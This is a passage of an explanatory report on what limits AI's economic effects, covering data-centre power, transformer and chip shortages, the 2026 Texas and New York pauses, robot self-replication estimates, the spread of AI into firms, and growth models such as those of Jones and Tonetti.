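The times in Amdahl's law add up because each step waits for the one before. A developer can start most of these steps at once, so the slowest one determines the opening date. The next table gives times in months for a hypothetical project whose developer orders everything on the same day.

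| Case | Power supply | Transformers | Building | Chips | Opens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | 48 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 48 |
| New gas turbines on site | 36 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 36 |
| Second-hand turbines on site | 12 | 30 | 20 | 12 | 30 |
| Second-hand turbines, and transformers ordered a year early | 12 | 18 | 20 | 12 | 20 |

Second-hand turbines arrive two years sooner than new ones, but the project opens only six months sooner because it then has to wait for transformers. Getting the chips faster would not make the project open sooner in any of the four cases.

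### How the shortage has moved since 2023

In 2023, buyers waited eight to eleven months for the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's processors. Its chairman, Mark Liu, said in September 2023 that the company was short of packaging capacity, not chips, and that he expected the shortage to last about eighteen months. TSMC expanded its packaging plants, and by early 2024 the wait had fallen to three or four months.

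Memory was the next part to run short. In May 2024, SK Hynix, the largest maker of the fast memory that AI chips use, said it had already sold nearly all of its 2025 output. In October 2025, it said customers had claimed everything it would make in 2026, including ordinary memory. Both kinds need the same factories, and the American manufacturer Micron estimates that fast memory takes about three times as much silicon as the same amount of ordinary memory. Phone and laptop makers therefore faced shortages and higher prices too.

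In November 2025, Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked finished buildings with power. But two months later, TSMC's head, C. C. Wei, said his customers had told him that they had arranged their power years ahead and that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck.

Both men could be right about their own part of the supply chain. If chips and memory limit the world's total computing power, delaying a site mostly sends its chips elsewhere. If power limits the total, chips pile up in storage. By late 2026 there was still no agreement on which limit mattered most. Cunningham and colleagues named power, capital and the growth of the wider economy as possible limits on future computing power, without ranking them. SemiAnalysis thought that equipment lead times or lawsuits might already set the schedule for some of the projects that local bans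 seemed to threaten. Most likely, chips and memory still do much to limit total supply, while power determines where and when new data centres open.

### How much electricity?

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and would use about 945 in 2030. The world could supply that much, but demand is concentrated in a few places. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, or 4.4 per cent of the country's electricity. It expected them to use 325 to 580 by 2028, or 6.7 to 12 per cent.

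SemiAnalysis's forecast suggests that the upper end of that range is plausible. If the 38 GW due in 2027 ran at an average of 70 per cent of capacity, it would use about 230 terawatt-hours a year, more than all American data centres used in 2023.

Requests to connect to the grid greatly exaggerate future demand. A developer may file several requests and build only one of the projects. By August 2026, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, was tracking more than 1,800 projects totalling 474 GW, over five times the grid's record peak demand. KERA News' *Data center approvals in Texas halted until audits completed* (2026) reports that about 90 per cent of the new requests were for data centres. Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026) reports that the chair of the state's utility regulator said much of this demand would never arrive.

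A better guide is what developers are building or planning. *Data Centers Can Lower Your Electric Bill*, by Life:Powered, a group that favours the industry, cites estimates of 4.7 GW under construction in Texas and nearly 29 GW planned, together about 8 per cent of what data centres have requested. Speculative requests still do harm, because grid engineers have to sort them from the real ones before they can plan new lines.

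### Local opposition

Many Americans don't want a data centre nearby, mostly because of its noise and its use of water and power. In an August 2026 poll, 75 per cent said they would oppose one near their home, whereas a year earlier people had been about evenly split.

Estimates of the effect vary widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. For the second quarter, the same group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). For the third quarter, McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives $64 billion of halted investment, while Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) relays a count by the news site Heatmap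 of about $130 billion cancelled. Heatmap considers its count too low because only about 60 per cent of projects disclose their cost.

These sums are large even compared with the more than $800 billion that the biggest technology companies expect to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. But developers would have spent the money for a cancelled project over several years, and they tend to abandon projects early, when some would have failed anyway. A company may also build the same data centre in another county.

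SemiAnalysis instead estimated how much capacity would open late. It examined more than 300 local moratoriums, which are temporary bans on new projects, and found 21 GW of planned data centres in the areas they covered. Only three projects were likely to be delayed. Their combined 2.3 GW is 6 per cent of the capacity expected in 2027. Most moratoriums stop new applications without revoking earlier approvals, and some expire before a project needs its next permit.

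The two kinds of count are compatible because cancellations mostly affect projects that would have opened in 2028 or later. Even severe opposition would therefore barely change the forecast for 2027. The forecasts for later years will be a better test of whether opposition is reducing construction.

In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul stopped new data centres of 50 MW or more for a year while the state writes rules for them. WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026) reports that 30 applications were pending and that at least 15 other states were considering a ban or moratorium. SemiAnalysis attributes 0.8 GW of its 2.3 GW of delay to New York.

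### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT, the state's grid operator, to stop approving grid connections for data centres until it had audited them. KERA News found that the order covered only some projects.

| Type of project | Effect of the August order |
|---|---|
| 75 MW or more, seeking an ERCOT connection (about 300 projects) | ERCOT must check that the project is ready to build before studying its connection |
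| 25–75 MW (over 150 projects) | The developer must answer a survey, but the local utility can still connect the project |
| Under 25 MW | None |
| Any size, with its own power plant and no grid connection | None |
| Outside ERCOT's area, such as El Paso | Unclear |

ERCOT had planned to check whether the large projects had land and permits while it studied their connections. The order made it finish the checks first, but ERCOT kept April 2027 as the study's expected completion date. Beth Garza, a former independent monitor of the Texas electricity market, doubted that the study would be ready by then, with or without the pause.

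On 21 September, Abbott issued a second, broader order, telling the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits for data centres until ERCOT had finished its review, according to Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026). According to the law firm Bracewell, this applied whether or not a project was in ERCOT's queue, so companies could no longer avoid the pause by generating their own power. Campaigners found that the regulator's automated system was still clearing some construction permits, and the regulator then shut the system down, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

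The halt on permits lasted eight weeks. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November, and the regulator resumed normal reviews on 16 November, before ERCOT had published its findings. Kern reports that the first permit after the halt appears to have gone to SpaceX, for a $24 billion data centre. By 3 December, 95 per cent of the audited projects had answered ERCOT's questions, and ERCOT planned to finish the audit by 10 December, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised another moratorium when she takes office in January.

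The uncertainty may do more damage than the eight weeks, because a developer who orders a transformer today has to guess which rules will apply when it arrives in two and a half years.

### Ways around the grid

Many developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site. Chevron, for example, plans a gas plant in West Texas that will supply only a Microsoft data centre. But these developers may have to wait for turbines instead, and smaller turbines that are available sooner tend to burn more fuel for the same power. On-site generation can also increase local opposition. Elon Musk's Colossus 2 data centre drew protests over 59 gas turbines that ran without permits.

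New electricity users require less new equipment if they can cut their consumption when demand peaks. Power companies build grids for the few hours a year when people use the most electricity, so grids have spare capacity the rest of the time. Researchers at Duke University calculated in 2025 that American grids could serve 76 GW of new demand without new power stations if the new users cut their annual consumption by 0.25 per cent. That equals switching off completely for about 22 hours a year, though most cuts would be partial and spread over more hours.

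This looks worthwhile for a company that would otherwise wait years, since it loses very little computing. A company can pause a training run more easily than a service people are using. But the researchers did not check whether local power lines could carry the extra electricity, so some sites would still have to wait for new lines. Since 2025, Texas law has required large new users to accept disconnection in an emergency, which provides part of the benefit.

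Companies can also build data centers where power is plentiful. China added over 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, mostly solar, while the US added about 50 GW. But American export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to the best AI chips. The Gulf states have energy and money, but need American permission to import the chips.

### Could machines build the machines?

All these ways around the grid still depend on people to build turbines, lines and fabs. If robots could do that work and also build more robots, the workforce could grow as fast as robots were made. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) places this last of three stages. AI first improves its own software, and the main delay is the three months or so it takes to train a new model. It then designs better chips, which take many months to reach production. Finally, robots build more fabs, and each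 round takes years.

Forethought thinks chip production, the slowest of the three loops, is the most likely to keep accelerating once it is fully automated. Leaving aside regulation and conflict, Forethought puts the chance at about 80 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent for software alone. New ideas for software may become harder to find, but twice as many robots can build about twice as many robots, as long as they have materials and energy.

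Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, also of Forethought, explored this idea in 2025 under the name "industrial explosion". They expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, perhaps through cameras and earphones. They estimate that better individual work would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. Together, these changes would multiply output by 12, which they round down to about 10.

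In the second stage, robots replace the workers and factories can copy themselves. In the third, very small machines build things from atoms up. Nobody has built such machines, and it's disputed whether anyone could.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast the robots would multiply in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and unlimited AI to run it.

The first treats manufacturing as one large machine for making factories. In 2022, American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to produce $2.6 trillion of value. At that rate they would replicate their capital in

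5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

This estimate leaves out the cost of labour, but Davidson and Hadshar think round-the-clock operation would more than offset it. They also think better management would reduce the time to about a year.

The second estimate is based on how long a robot would take to earn back its cost. A manual worker in the US earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, twice as productively, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the extra robots would also need new factories, and building those in a hurry would be very expensive. With allowances for this expense and for cheaper planning by AI, the estimate is again about a year.

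The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. The numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years at times, so doubling in one year would be fast but not far from what has happened before.

Growth would then speed up, because manufacturers learn to make things more cheaply as they make more. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from past industries that the cost of a robot would halve after the number of robots doubled one to five times. If robots cost half as much, the same resources produce twice as many, so the next doubling takes half as long.

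One estimate of the upper limit on speed comes from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, and both have brains that control complicated behaviour. Matter can therefore copy itself quickly, but an industrial economy has to reproduce thousands of kinds of machine, while a rat needs only food. As a commenter pointed out, the fly is also a questionable upper limit, because evolution may not have found the fastest possible design.

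In reply to the same commenter, Davidson noted that the estimates assume robots put all their output into making more robots. This assumption matters more than the choice of animal. At present, people consume about 80 per cent of what the economy produces and reinvest 20 per cent. If that continued, each doubling would take five times as long. The table shows how long the number of robots would take to double ten times, or grow about a thousandfold.

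| Doublings needed to halve the cost | All output reinvested | 20% reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 10 years |
| 3 | 5.4 years | 27 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years | 37.5 years |
| Cost never falls | 10 years | 50 years |

Davidson and Hadshar think companies had made about 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025. A thousandfold increase would bring that to 100 million, equal to roughly 3 per cent of the world's workforce. The early doublings would therefore change the economy much less than the later ones.

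### What robots can do so far

Industrial robots are already common, but they mostly repeat fixed movements. Factories installed about 542,000 in 2024, nearly the same number as in 2023, and had about 4.7 million in use. Robots that could build a fab or repair a turbine would need to cope with unfamiliar situations, and there is far less data to train them on than text to train language models.

Humanoid robots are meant to be more flexible. Omdia, a research firm, estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 in 2025. In January 2026, the Chinese manufacturer UBTech said its factory model was 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks, such as stacking boxes. That month, Elon Musk said Tesla was not yet using its Optimus robot for a significant amount of work in its factories.

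Using UBTech's figures, a $100,000 robot that works three times a person's hours at 30 to 50 per cent of a person's productivity would do $36,000 to $60,000 worth of work a year. It would pay for itself in 20 to 33 months instead of five, not counting the time needed to build a new factory. Better software might close much of the productivity gap quickly, since AI could improve a robot's control without changing its body. But a single kind of robot can't copy itself, however fast it works, if it can do only some of the tasks needed to make another.

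The first stage doesn't need robots, so it could come sooner. But in the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI advice had no clear benefit for laboratory novices on the main tasks. The threefold gain from better-run firms is also doubtful. Some firms are more productive because they have better machines or more valuable products, which instructions through an earphone would not supply. Workers who produced ten times as much would also need roughly ten times the materials.

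### Mines, materials and specialised suppliers

S&P Global estimates that mines that opened between 2020 and 2023 took about 18 years on average to go from discovery of the deposit to opening. Construction took only a few of those years. The rest went to exploration, permits and raising money, so governments and investors could shorten the wait.

Even a shorter wait would be a problem for an economy that doubles every year. Suppose a new mine takes ten years to open and demand for its metal doubles annually. To meet demand in the tenth year, mining companies would have to start work now on new mines with 512 times today's total capacity. No investor would pay for that based on a forecast. Robot makers could use metal intended for other products at first, but that would help only while they needed a small share of it.

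Davidson and Hadshar reply that no shortage of a material has ever stopped the world economy from growing, because people have found substitutes or better ways to extract it. They also point out that the human body can do manual work even though it consists mostly of common elements such as carbon and oxygen. This is a good argument that materials don't set the final limit on growth, but a much weaker one that they won't slow it, because finding a substitute takes research, and redesigning a product around it takes more.

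The motors in many robots use magnets made with rare-earth metals, and China produces about 90 per cent of the world's supply. When China began requiring export licences for some of these magnets in April 2025, Elon Musk said the change had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot.

American aircraft production in the Second World War shows how fast industry can grow and how that growth can slow. Production rose from about 6,000 aircraft in 1940 to 96,000 in 1944, doubling each year on average. Much of the growth came from converting car factories and hiring people who had been out of work. Once manufacturers had used most of these factories and workers, growth slowed, and output in 1944 was only 12 per cent higher than in 1943.

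Chip-making may be the hardest industry to copy. The most advanced chips require machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML makes these machines, using mirrors that only the German company Zeiss supplies. ASML sold 53 machines in 2023 and 44 in 2024. In their first calculation, Davidson and Hadshar overlook such suppliers because they add up dollars, so a dollar of furniture counts as much as a dollar of ASML's machines. The calculation also relies on the assumption that factories could gain a lot by running day and night, which chip factories already do.

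If the number of robots doubled every year while the supply of chipmaking machines grew by 20 per cent a year, after five years there would be 32 times as many robots but only 2.5 times as many of the machines. Each robot needs chips to control it and a share of the chips in a data centre, so the number of useful robots could not grow 32-fold unless each needed much less computing power.

China's attempt to build its own version of ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machine suggests that copying it takes years, even with money and a strong reason to hurry. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers, including former ASML employees, had a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. AI could help with the design,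 but the engineers would still have to make the mirrors, test them and try again.

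## How fast do firms and public institutions take up AI?

More chips and better models change little until people use them at work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI's diffusion, or spread into actual use, will take decades even if the technology itself improves very quickly. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which still changed the world a great deal.

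### From invention to reorganisation

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for a talk on the essay.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What tends to slow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers improve what AI can do | Large language models | Ideas and computing power |
| Product | Companies build something people can use | An AI code editor | Making it reliable |
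| Adoption | People and firms start to use it | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Habits and learning |
| Reorganisation | Firms, laws and customs change to suit it | Highly personalised software | Getting many people to agree |

Factory owners who used electric motors to turn their old shafts had adopted electricity but had not reorganised around it. Similarly, a company can now offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but this completes only the product stage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically. This product change removed much of the delay at once, but changing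 how a hospital or a ministry works takes more than a software update.

### Work where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where errors do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 applications of machine learning to decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime or which children are at risk of abuse. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They attribute much of the lag to safety, because a complex model is harder to test for every situation that will arise.

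One of their examples is a tool from the software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor had already spotted the problem. This is a good argument for caution, but it doesn't show that hospitals are cautious, because they were already using the tool when outside researchers found how badly it performed.

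Self-driving cars are better evidence of slow progress. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving produces better data. But their improvement took over two decades, because companies could safely expand their tests only in small steps.

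Other delays have little to do with safety. Much of what a firm knows is in its employees' heads, where AI can't learn from it, so each firm may have to work out how to use AI by trial and error. Public institutions also have to get people with different interests to agree. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the problems this causes have become obvious.

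The argument depends heavily on AI resembling earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* objects that a slow start doesn't prove the resemblance. AI might help its owner redesign the factory, which an electric motor could not do. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI with good general skills would need much less feedback from each new field. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

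### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation can also hide a technology's benefits from official statistics, as Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) explain in *The Productivity J-Curve*. A firm that adopts a new technology has to invest in retraining its staff and redesigning its work. The statistics count the hours this takes but mostly leave out the value of the result, so they understate productivity at first. Later, the firm produces more because of this investment, and the statistics overstate productivity growth because they mostly left the investment out. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like a J.

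In a hypothetical firm, 100 employees each make one unit of goods a year. Ten of them then stop making goods and spend two years reorganising the work. The last column assumes that their reorganising is worth as much as the goods they would have made.

| Year | Employees making goods | Employees reorganising | Measured output | Output including reorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
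| 1 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 115 | 115 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 per cent in the first year and rises by 28 per cent in the third. The true rise in the third year is 15 per cent, and part of that comes from the two years of reorganising.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted American data for unmeasured investment related to computer hardware and software. They estimated that productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than the official measure. In a 2018 version of their paper, they found the effect of AI was still small but growing.

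The J-curve can't explain every disappointing result, because a firm that wastes time on a useless tool sees the same dip in productivity. The explanation depends on whether firms are investing in new ways of working. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that most firms had mainly bought subscriptions. Unlike in earlier waves of technology, the typical firm had added little capital per worker. Unless their employees are spending a lot of unrecorded time on reorganisation, these firms have made little hidden investment and have less reason to expect productivity to climb later.

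### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau runs the largest of the recent surveys. It covers 1.2 million businesses and sends questions to 200,000 of them every two weeks (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the older figures are not comparable with the new ones.

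*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) instead surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Jeffrey Allen, 2026) and *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (Stanford Digital Economy Lab) report individuals' own accounts of their AI use. The investment bank Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 alumni of its programme for small businesses, according to *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (The Tribune, 2026). Business owners who join such a programme may be unusually ambitious, so the result doesn't represent small businesses in general.

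| Group | What counts as use | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US firms | AI in any business function | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees | AI in any business function | Average of six surveys to October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Active use, according to an executive | Published February 2026 | 69% |
| US individuals | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
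| US individuals | Generative AI for work or personal life | May 2026 | 62% |
| Goldman Sachs alumni | Any use by the business | August 2026 | 86% |

The Census figure is low partly because most American firms are tiny. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that those firms had 32 per cent of all employees. Managers may also not know about, or not count, their employees' use of chatbots.

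The share of firms using AI is growing steadily. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied based on Census data, puts it at 17.3 per cent in early November 2025, about seven points below the latest figure. If the share keeps rising by the same number of points a year, half of American firms will use AI by late 2029. Firms have also become fairly good at predicting their own use. According to TechInformed, over 20 per cent expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 per cent were using it by the second quarter of 2026.

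But many of these firms use AI very little. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three. Only 18 per cent of the Goldman Sachs alumni who used AI had fully integrated it into their main operations.

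Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* concludes that AI is nevertheless spreading faster than most technologies in history. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew more than tenfold in about two years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people will try a free app out of curiosity, and that ChatGPT apparently took about another year to reach 200 million users. They also cite an estimate that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

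Revenue is stronger evidence of use, because customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. But it can still come largely from heavy users such as programmers, while most other workplaces change little. The figures are consistent with each other if firms are adopting AI quickly but few have yet reorganised.

### Rules and vested interests

Some industries might gain little even if every firm in them used AI well. In *Heretical thoughts on AI* (2023), Dourado argues that technology isn't the main bottleneck in four large parts of the American economy.

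In housing, Dourado blamed the cost of homes in big cities mostly on local building rules. Even with the internet, estate agents still charged commissions of nearly 6 per cent on most homes. In energy, building a power plant or a transmission line involves years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. In transport, the government opposed removing even one crew member from freight trains, and had banned supersonic flight over land for 50 years. In health, the cost of a clinical trial had risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mainly, he thought, because the industry works badly. He did expect AI to transform the media, which has few such barriers, but he put that industry at only about 2 per cent of the world economy.

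Two of Dourado's examples have since changed. American estate agents agreed to new commission rules in 2024 to settle a lawsuit, and President Trump ordered regulators in June 2025 to lift the supersonic ban. Courts and politicians made these changes, which supports Dourado's view of where the bottleneck was but also shows that such rules can change. Self-driving cars fit his argument less well. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, American regulators took a light-touch approach to them, so the long wait was mostly for the cars to become safe enough.

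### A permit for a power line

The table gives invented times, in months, for the steps in a hypothetical power line project across public land. Each step starts only after the previous one ends. In the third column, AI does most of the writing and analysis. The last column adds three reforms: the agency has enough staff, the state rather than each county approves the route, and courts hear challenges sooner.

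| Step | Now | With AI | With AI and reforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the route and write the application | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Survey wildlife over two springs | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Wait for agency staff | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Write the draft environmental report | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Take public comments | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Answer comments and finish the report | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Get local approval | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| Defend the permit in court | 18 | 16 | 6 |
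| Total | 72 | 54 | 34 |

AI cuts the time to get a permit from six years to four and a half. Even if it did the three writing steps instantly, the permit would still take 46 months. The reforms save another 20 months, slightly more than AI did. With both changes, the wildlife survey takes up 41 per cent of the remaining time, and AI can shorten it only if earlier surveys already contain the answer.

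AI could also slow some steps down. Opponents can use it to write more objections, which the agency then has to read. Developers can file more speculative applications, as they already do for grid connections in Texas. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) describe a similar problem in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*. When AI helps both sides of a dispute produce more arguments, each has to answer the other's, so clients may not save money.

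### Could competition or public pressure speed things up?

Slow firms may lose their customers before they reorganise. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes the trading firm Citadel Securities' argument that AI able to improve itself would not spread any faster, because institutions change slowly. "Schumpeterian displacement" refers to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's idea that new firms drive out old ones. A new firm can organise its work around AI from the start, and Yotzov and colleagues found higher AI use at younger and more productive firms.

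But displacing existing firms also takes time. If AI-based firms start with 1 per cent of a market and double their share every two years, they will have 32 per cent after ten years. New firms also need permission to compete. American rules, for example, restrict who may give legal advice and who may own a law firm. A slow public planning department cannot be displaced in this way, because nobody can start a rival one.

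Rules can change quickly when enough people want them to. A commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado* relays a prediction that if AI designed cures for conditions such as obesity, public demand would force drug regulators to move fast. Governments have moved fast in emergencies before. During the Covid-19 pandemic, regulators approved vaccines quickly and, as Dourado notes, remote medical appointments became more common. Germany opened its first import terminal for liquefied natural gas in December 2022, ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine, helped by a law that waived the usual environmental assessment.

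In these cases, most people could see how waiting would hurt them. An ordinary power line benefits many people slightly, and they may never hear of it, but people who live near it know what they stand to lose. Public pressure can therefore also add delays, as it did when New York and Texas paused data centres.

### Which delays protect people?

A delay protects people if somebody uses the time to learn something or prevent harm. Independent testing would have exposed the faults in Epic's sepsis tool before doctors relied on it. In the power-line example, the wildlife survey produces new information and the comment period gives residents a say, but nobody benefits from the five months the application waits for staff. A lawsuit might correct a serious mistake, or an opponent might file one only to make the project too expensive.

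Caution doesn't always slow diffusion in the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four self-driving car companies and find that the more careful ones did better commercially. Waymo expanded conservatively and became the leader in safety, while Cruise moved faster, lost its licence and was due to shut down in 2025. The comparison covers only four companies, so better technology or luck could also explain the difference.

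How much delay is worthwhile also depends on what people use the AI for. In a 2024 survey, about 12 per cent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this reasonable, because even unreliable AI can help catch errors. A hospital would need much stronger evidence before letting the same chatbot make the diagnosis alone.

Some rules protect both the public and an industry. Lawyer licensing, for example, protects clients from bad advice and lawyers from cheaper competitors. A government can test how much each kind of protection matters by relaxing a rule for a few firms and watching for harm. Utah's Supreme Court has done this since 2020 by letting approved companies offer legal services without some of the usual restrictions while it monitors complaints.

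## How much do bottlenecks limit economic growth?

Average income in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Over that time Americans adopted electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, computers and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports Charles Jones's observation that none of these inventions seems to have changed the long-run growth rate. On a pessimistic reading, which Jones considers possible, the economy needed all of them just to keep growing at 2 per cent, and AI will only maintain that rate for a while longer.

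He also thinks growth could speed up a lot if AI and robots eventually do everything that people do. Until then, the gain depends on how much the tasks that still need people slow down the rest.

### Unlimited software

Charles Jones's simplest example is software, which makes up about 2 per cent of American output. He calculates that unlimited software would make the United States only about 2 per cent richer.

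To see why, divide the economy's work into software and everything else. If the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, total output *Y* follows

1/Y = a/S + b/R

Here *S* is the amount of software, *R* is the amount of everything else, and *a* and *b* are fixed weights. In a competitive market, software's share of spending, *s*, equals the share of 1/*Y* that comes from *a*/*S*. Unlimited software makes *a*/*S* zero, so only 1 − *s* of the original 1/*Y* is left, and output rises by a factor of

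1 / (1 − s)

If *s* is 0.02, this is 1/0.98, or about 1.02. The formula is the same as Amdahl's law, but with shares of spending instead of shares of time.

Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for any elasticity σ below one:

gain = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

They use a σ (the elasticity of substitution between tasks) of 0.3. Most studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because firms can respond to prices by changing which tasks machines do as well as by changing the mix of tasks. The table shows how many times richer the economy would become.

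| Work that becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of output) | 1.005 | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| A third of the economy | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Half of the economy | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 95% of the economy | 2.1 | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate that cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, makes up a third of the economy. With their elasticity, output would rise by less than a fifth even if AI did all of this work in unlimited amounts. Conversable Economist reports that Charles Jones's later journal article, which counts cognitive work as half of all inputs, puts the gain at 19 per cent. That figure matches the table if the article uses an elasticity of 0.2.

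These figures probably underestimate the gains, because the formula assumes that nothing else changes and that the people who used to do the cognitive work don't start doing other work. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as the people already doing them, the gain from automating a third of the economy would be 78 per cent instead of 19. The same effect raised 1.5 to 2.25 in Benjamin Jones's model of research. It takes time for an accountant to become an electrician, so the true gain would start near 19 per cent and rise as people retrained.

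The 2 per cent figure for software also uses a narrow definition. It is close to the software publishing industry's share and mostly leaves out programmers who work for banks or carmakers. But even if the true share were 5 per cent, with an elasticity of one half, unlimited software would raise output by only about 5 per cent.

Computers provide some evidence that the elasticity is below one. According to Jones and Tonetti, the share of American business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Firms use far more computing power than they did in 2000, but its price has fallen so much that they spend a smaller share of their income on it. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have grown as computing got cheaper.

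This evidence is useful but not conclusive. The share rose in the late 1990s even though computers were also getting cheaper very quickly then, presumably because firms were finding new uses for them. The data also end before most of the recent spending on AI data centres, which could push the share up again.

### Partial and full automation

In a chapter that first circulated in 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that bottlenecks may limit the effect of automation on economic growth. But they also found that growth could become explosive if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

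The difference depends on whether any essential input still grows slowly. Suppose machines do 95 per cent of tasks in unlimited amounts and people do the rest. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3, output rises to 3.6 times its previous level, but after that it can grow only as fast as people get better at the remaining 5 per cent. This is Baumol's cost disease applied to the whole economy. If machines do everything, extra output can be invested in more machines and research, which produce still more output, and no slow input limits growth.

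Economists use "explosive" growth in two senses. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* distinguishes growth that keeps accelerating without limit from growth so fast that output becomes infinite by a particular date. Output can't become infinite, so a model that predicts this must leave out some physical limit. The prediction still implies that growth would become extremely fast before output reached that limit.

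### Automation since 1950

Jones and Tonetti tried to measure how much past growth came from automation. Their model has a fixed list of tasks, all of them essential. A person or a machine can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks.

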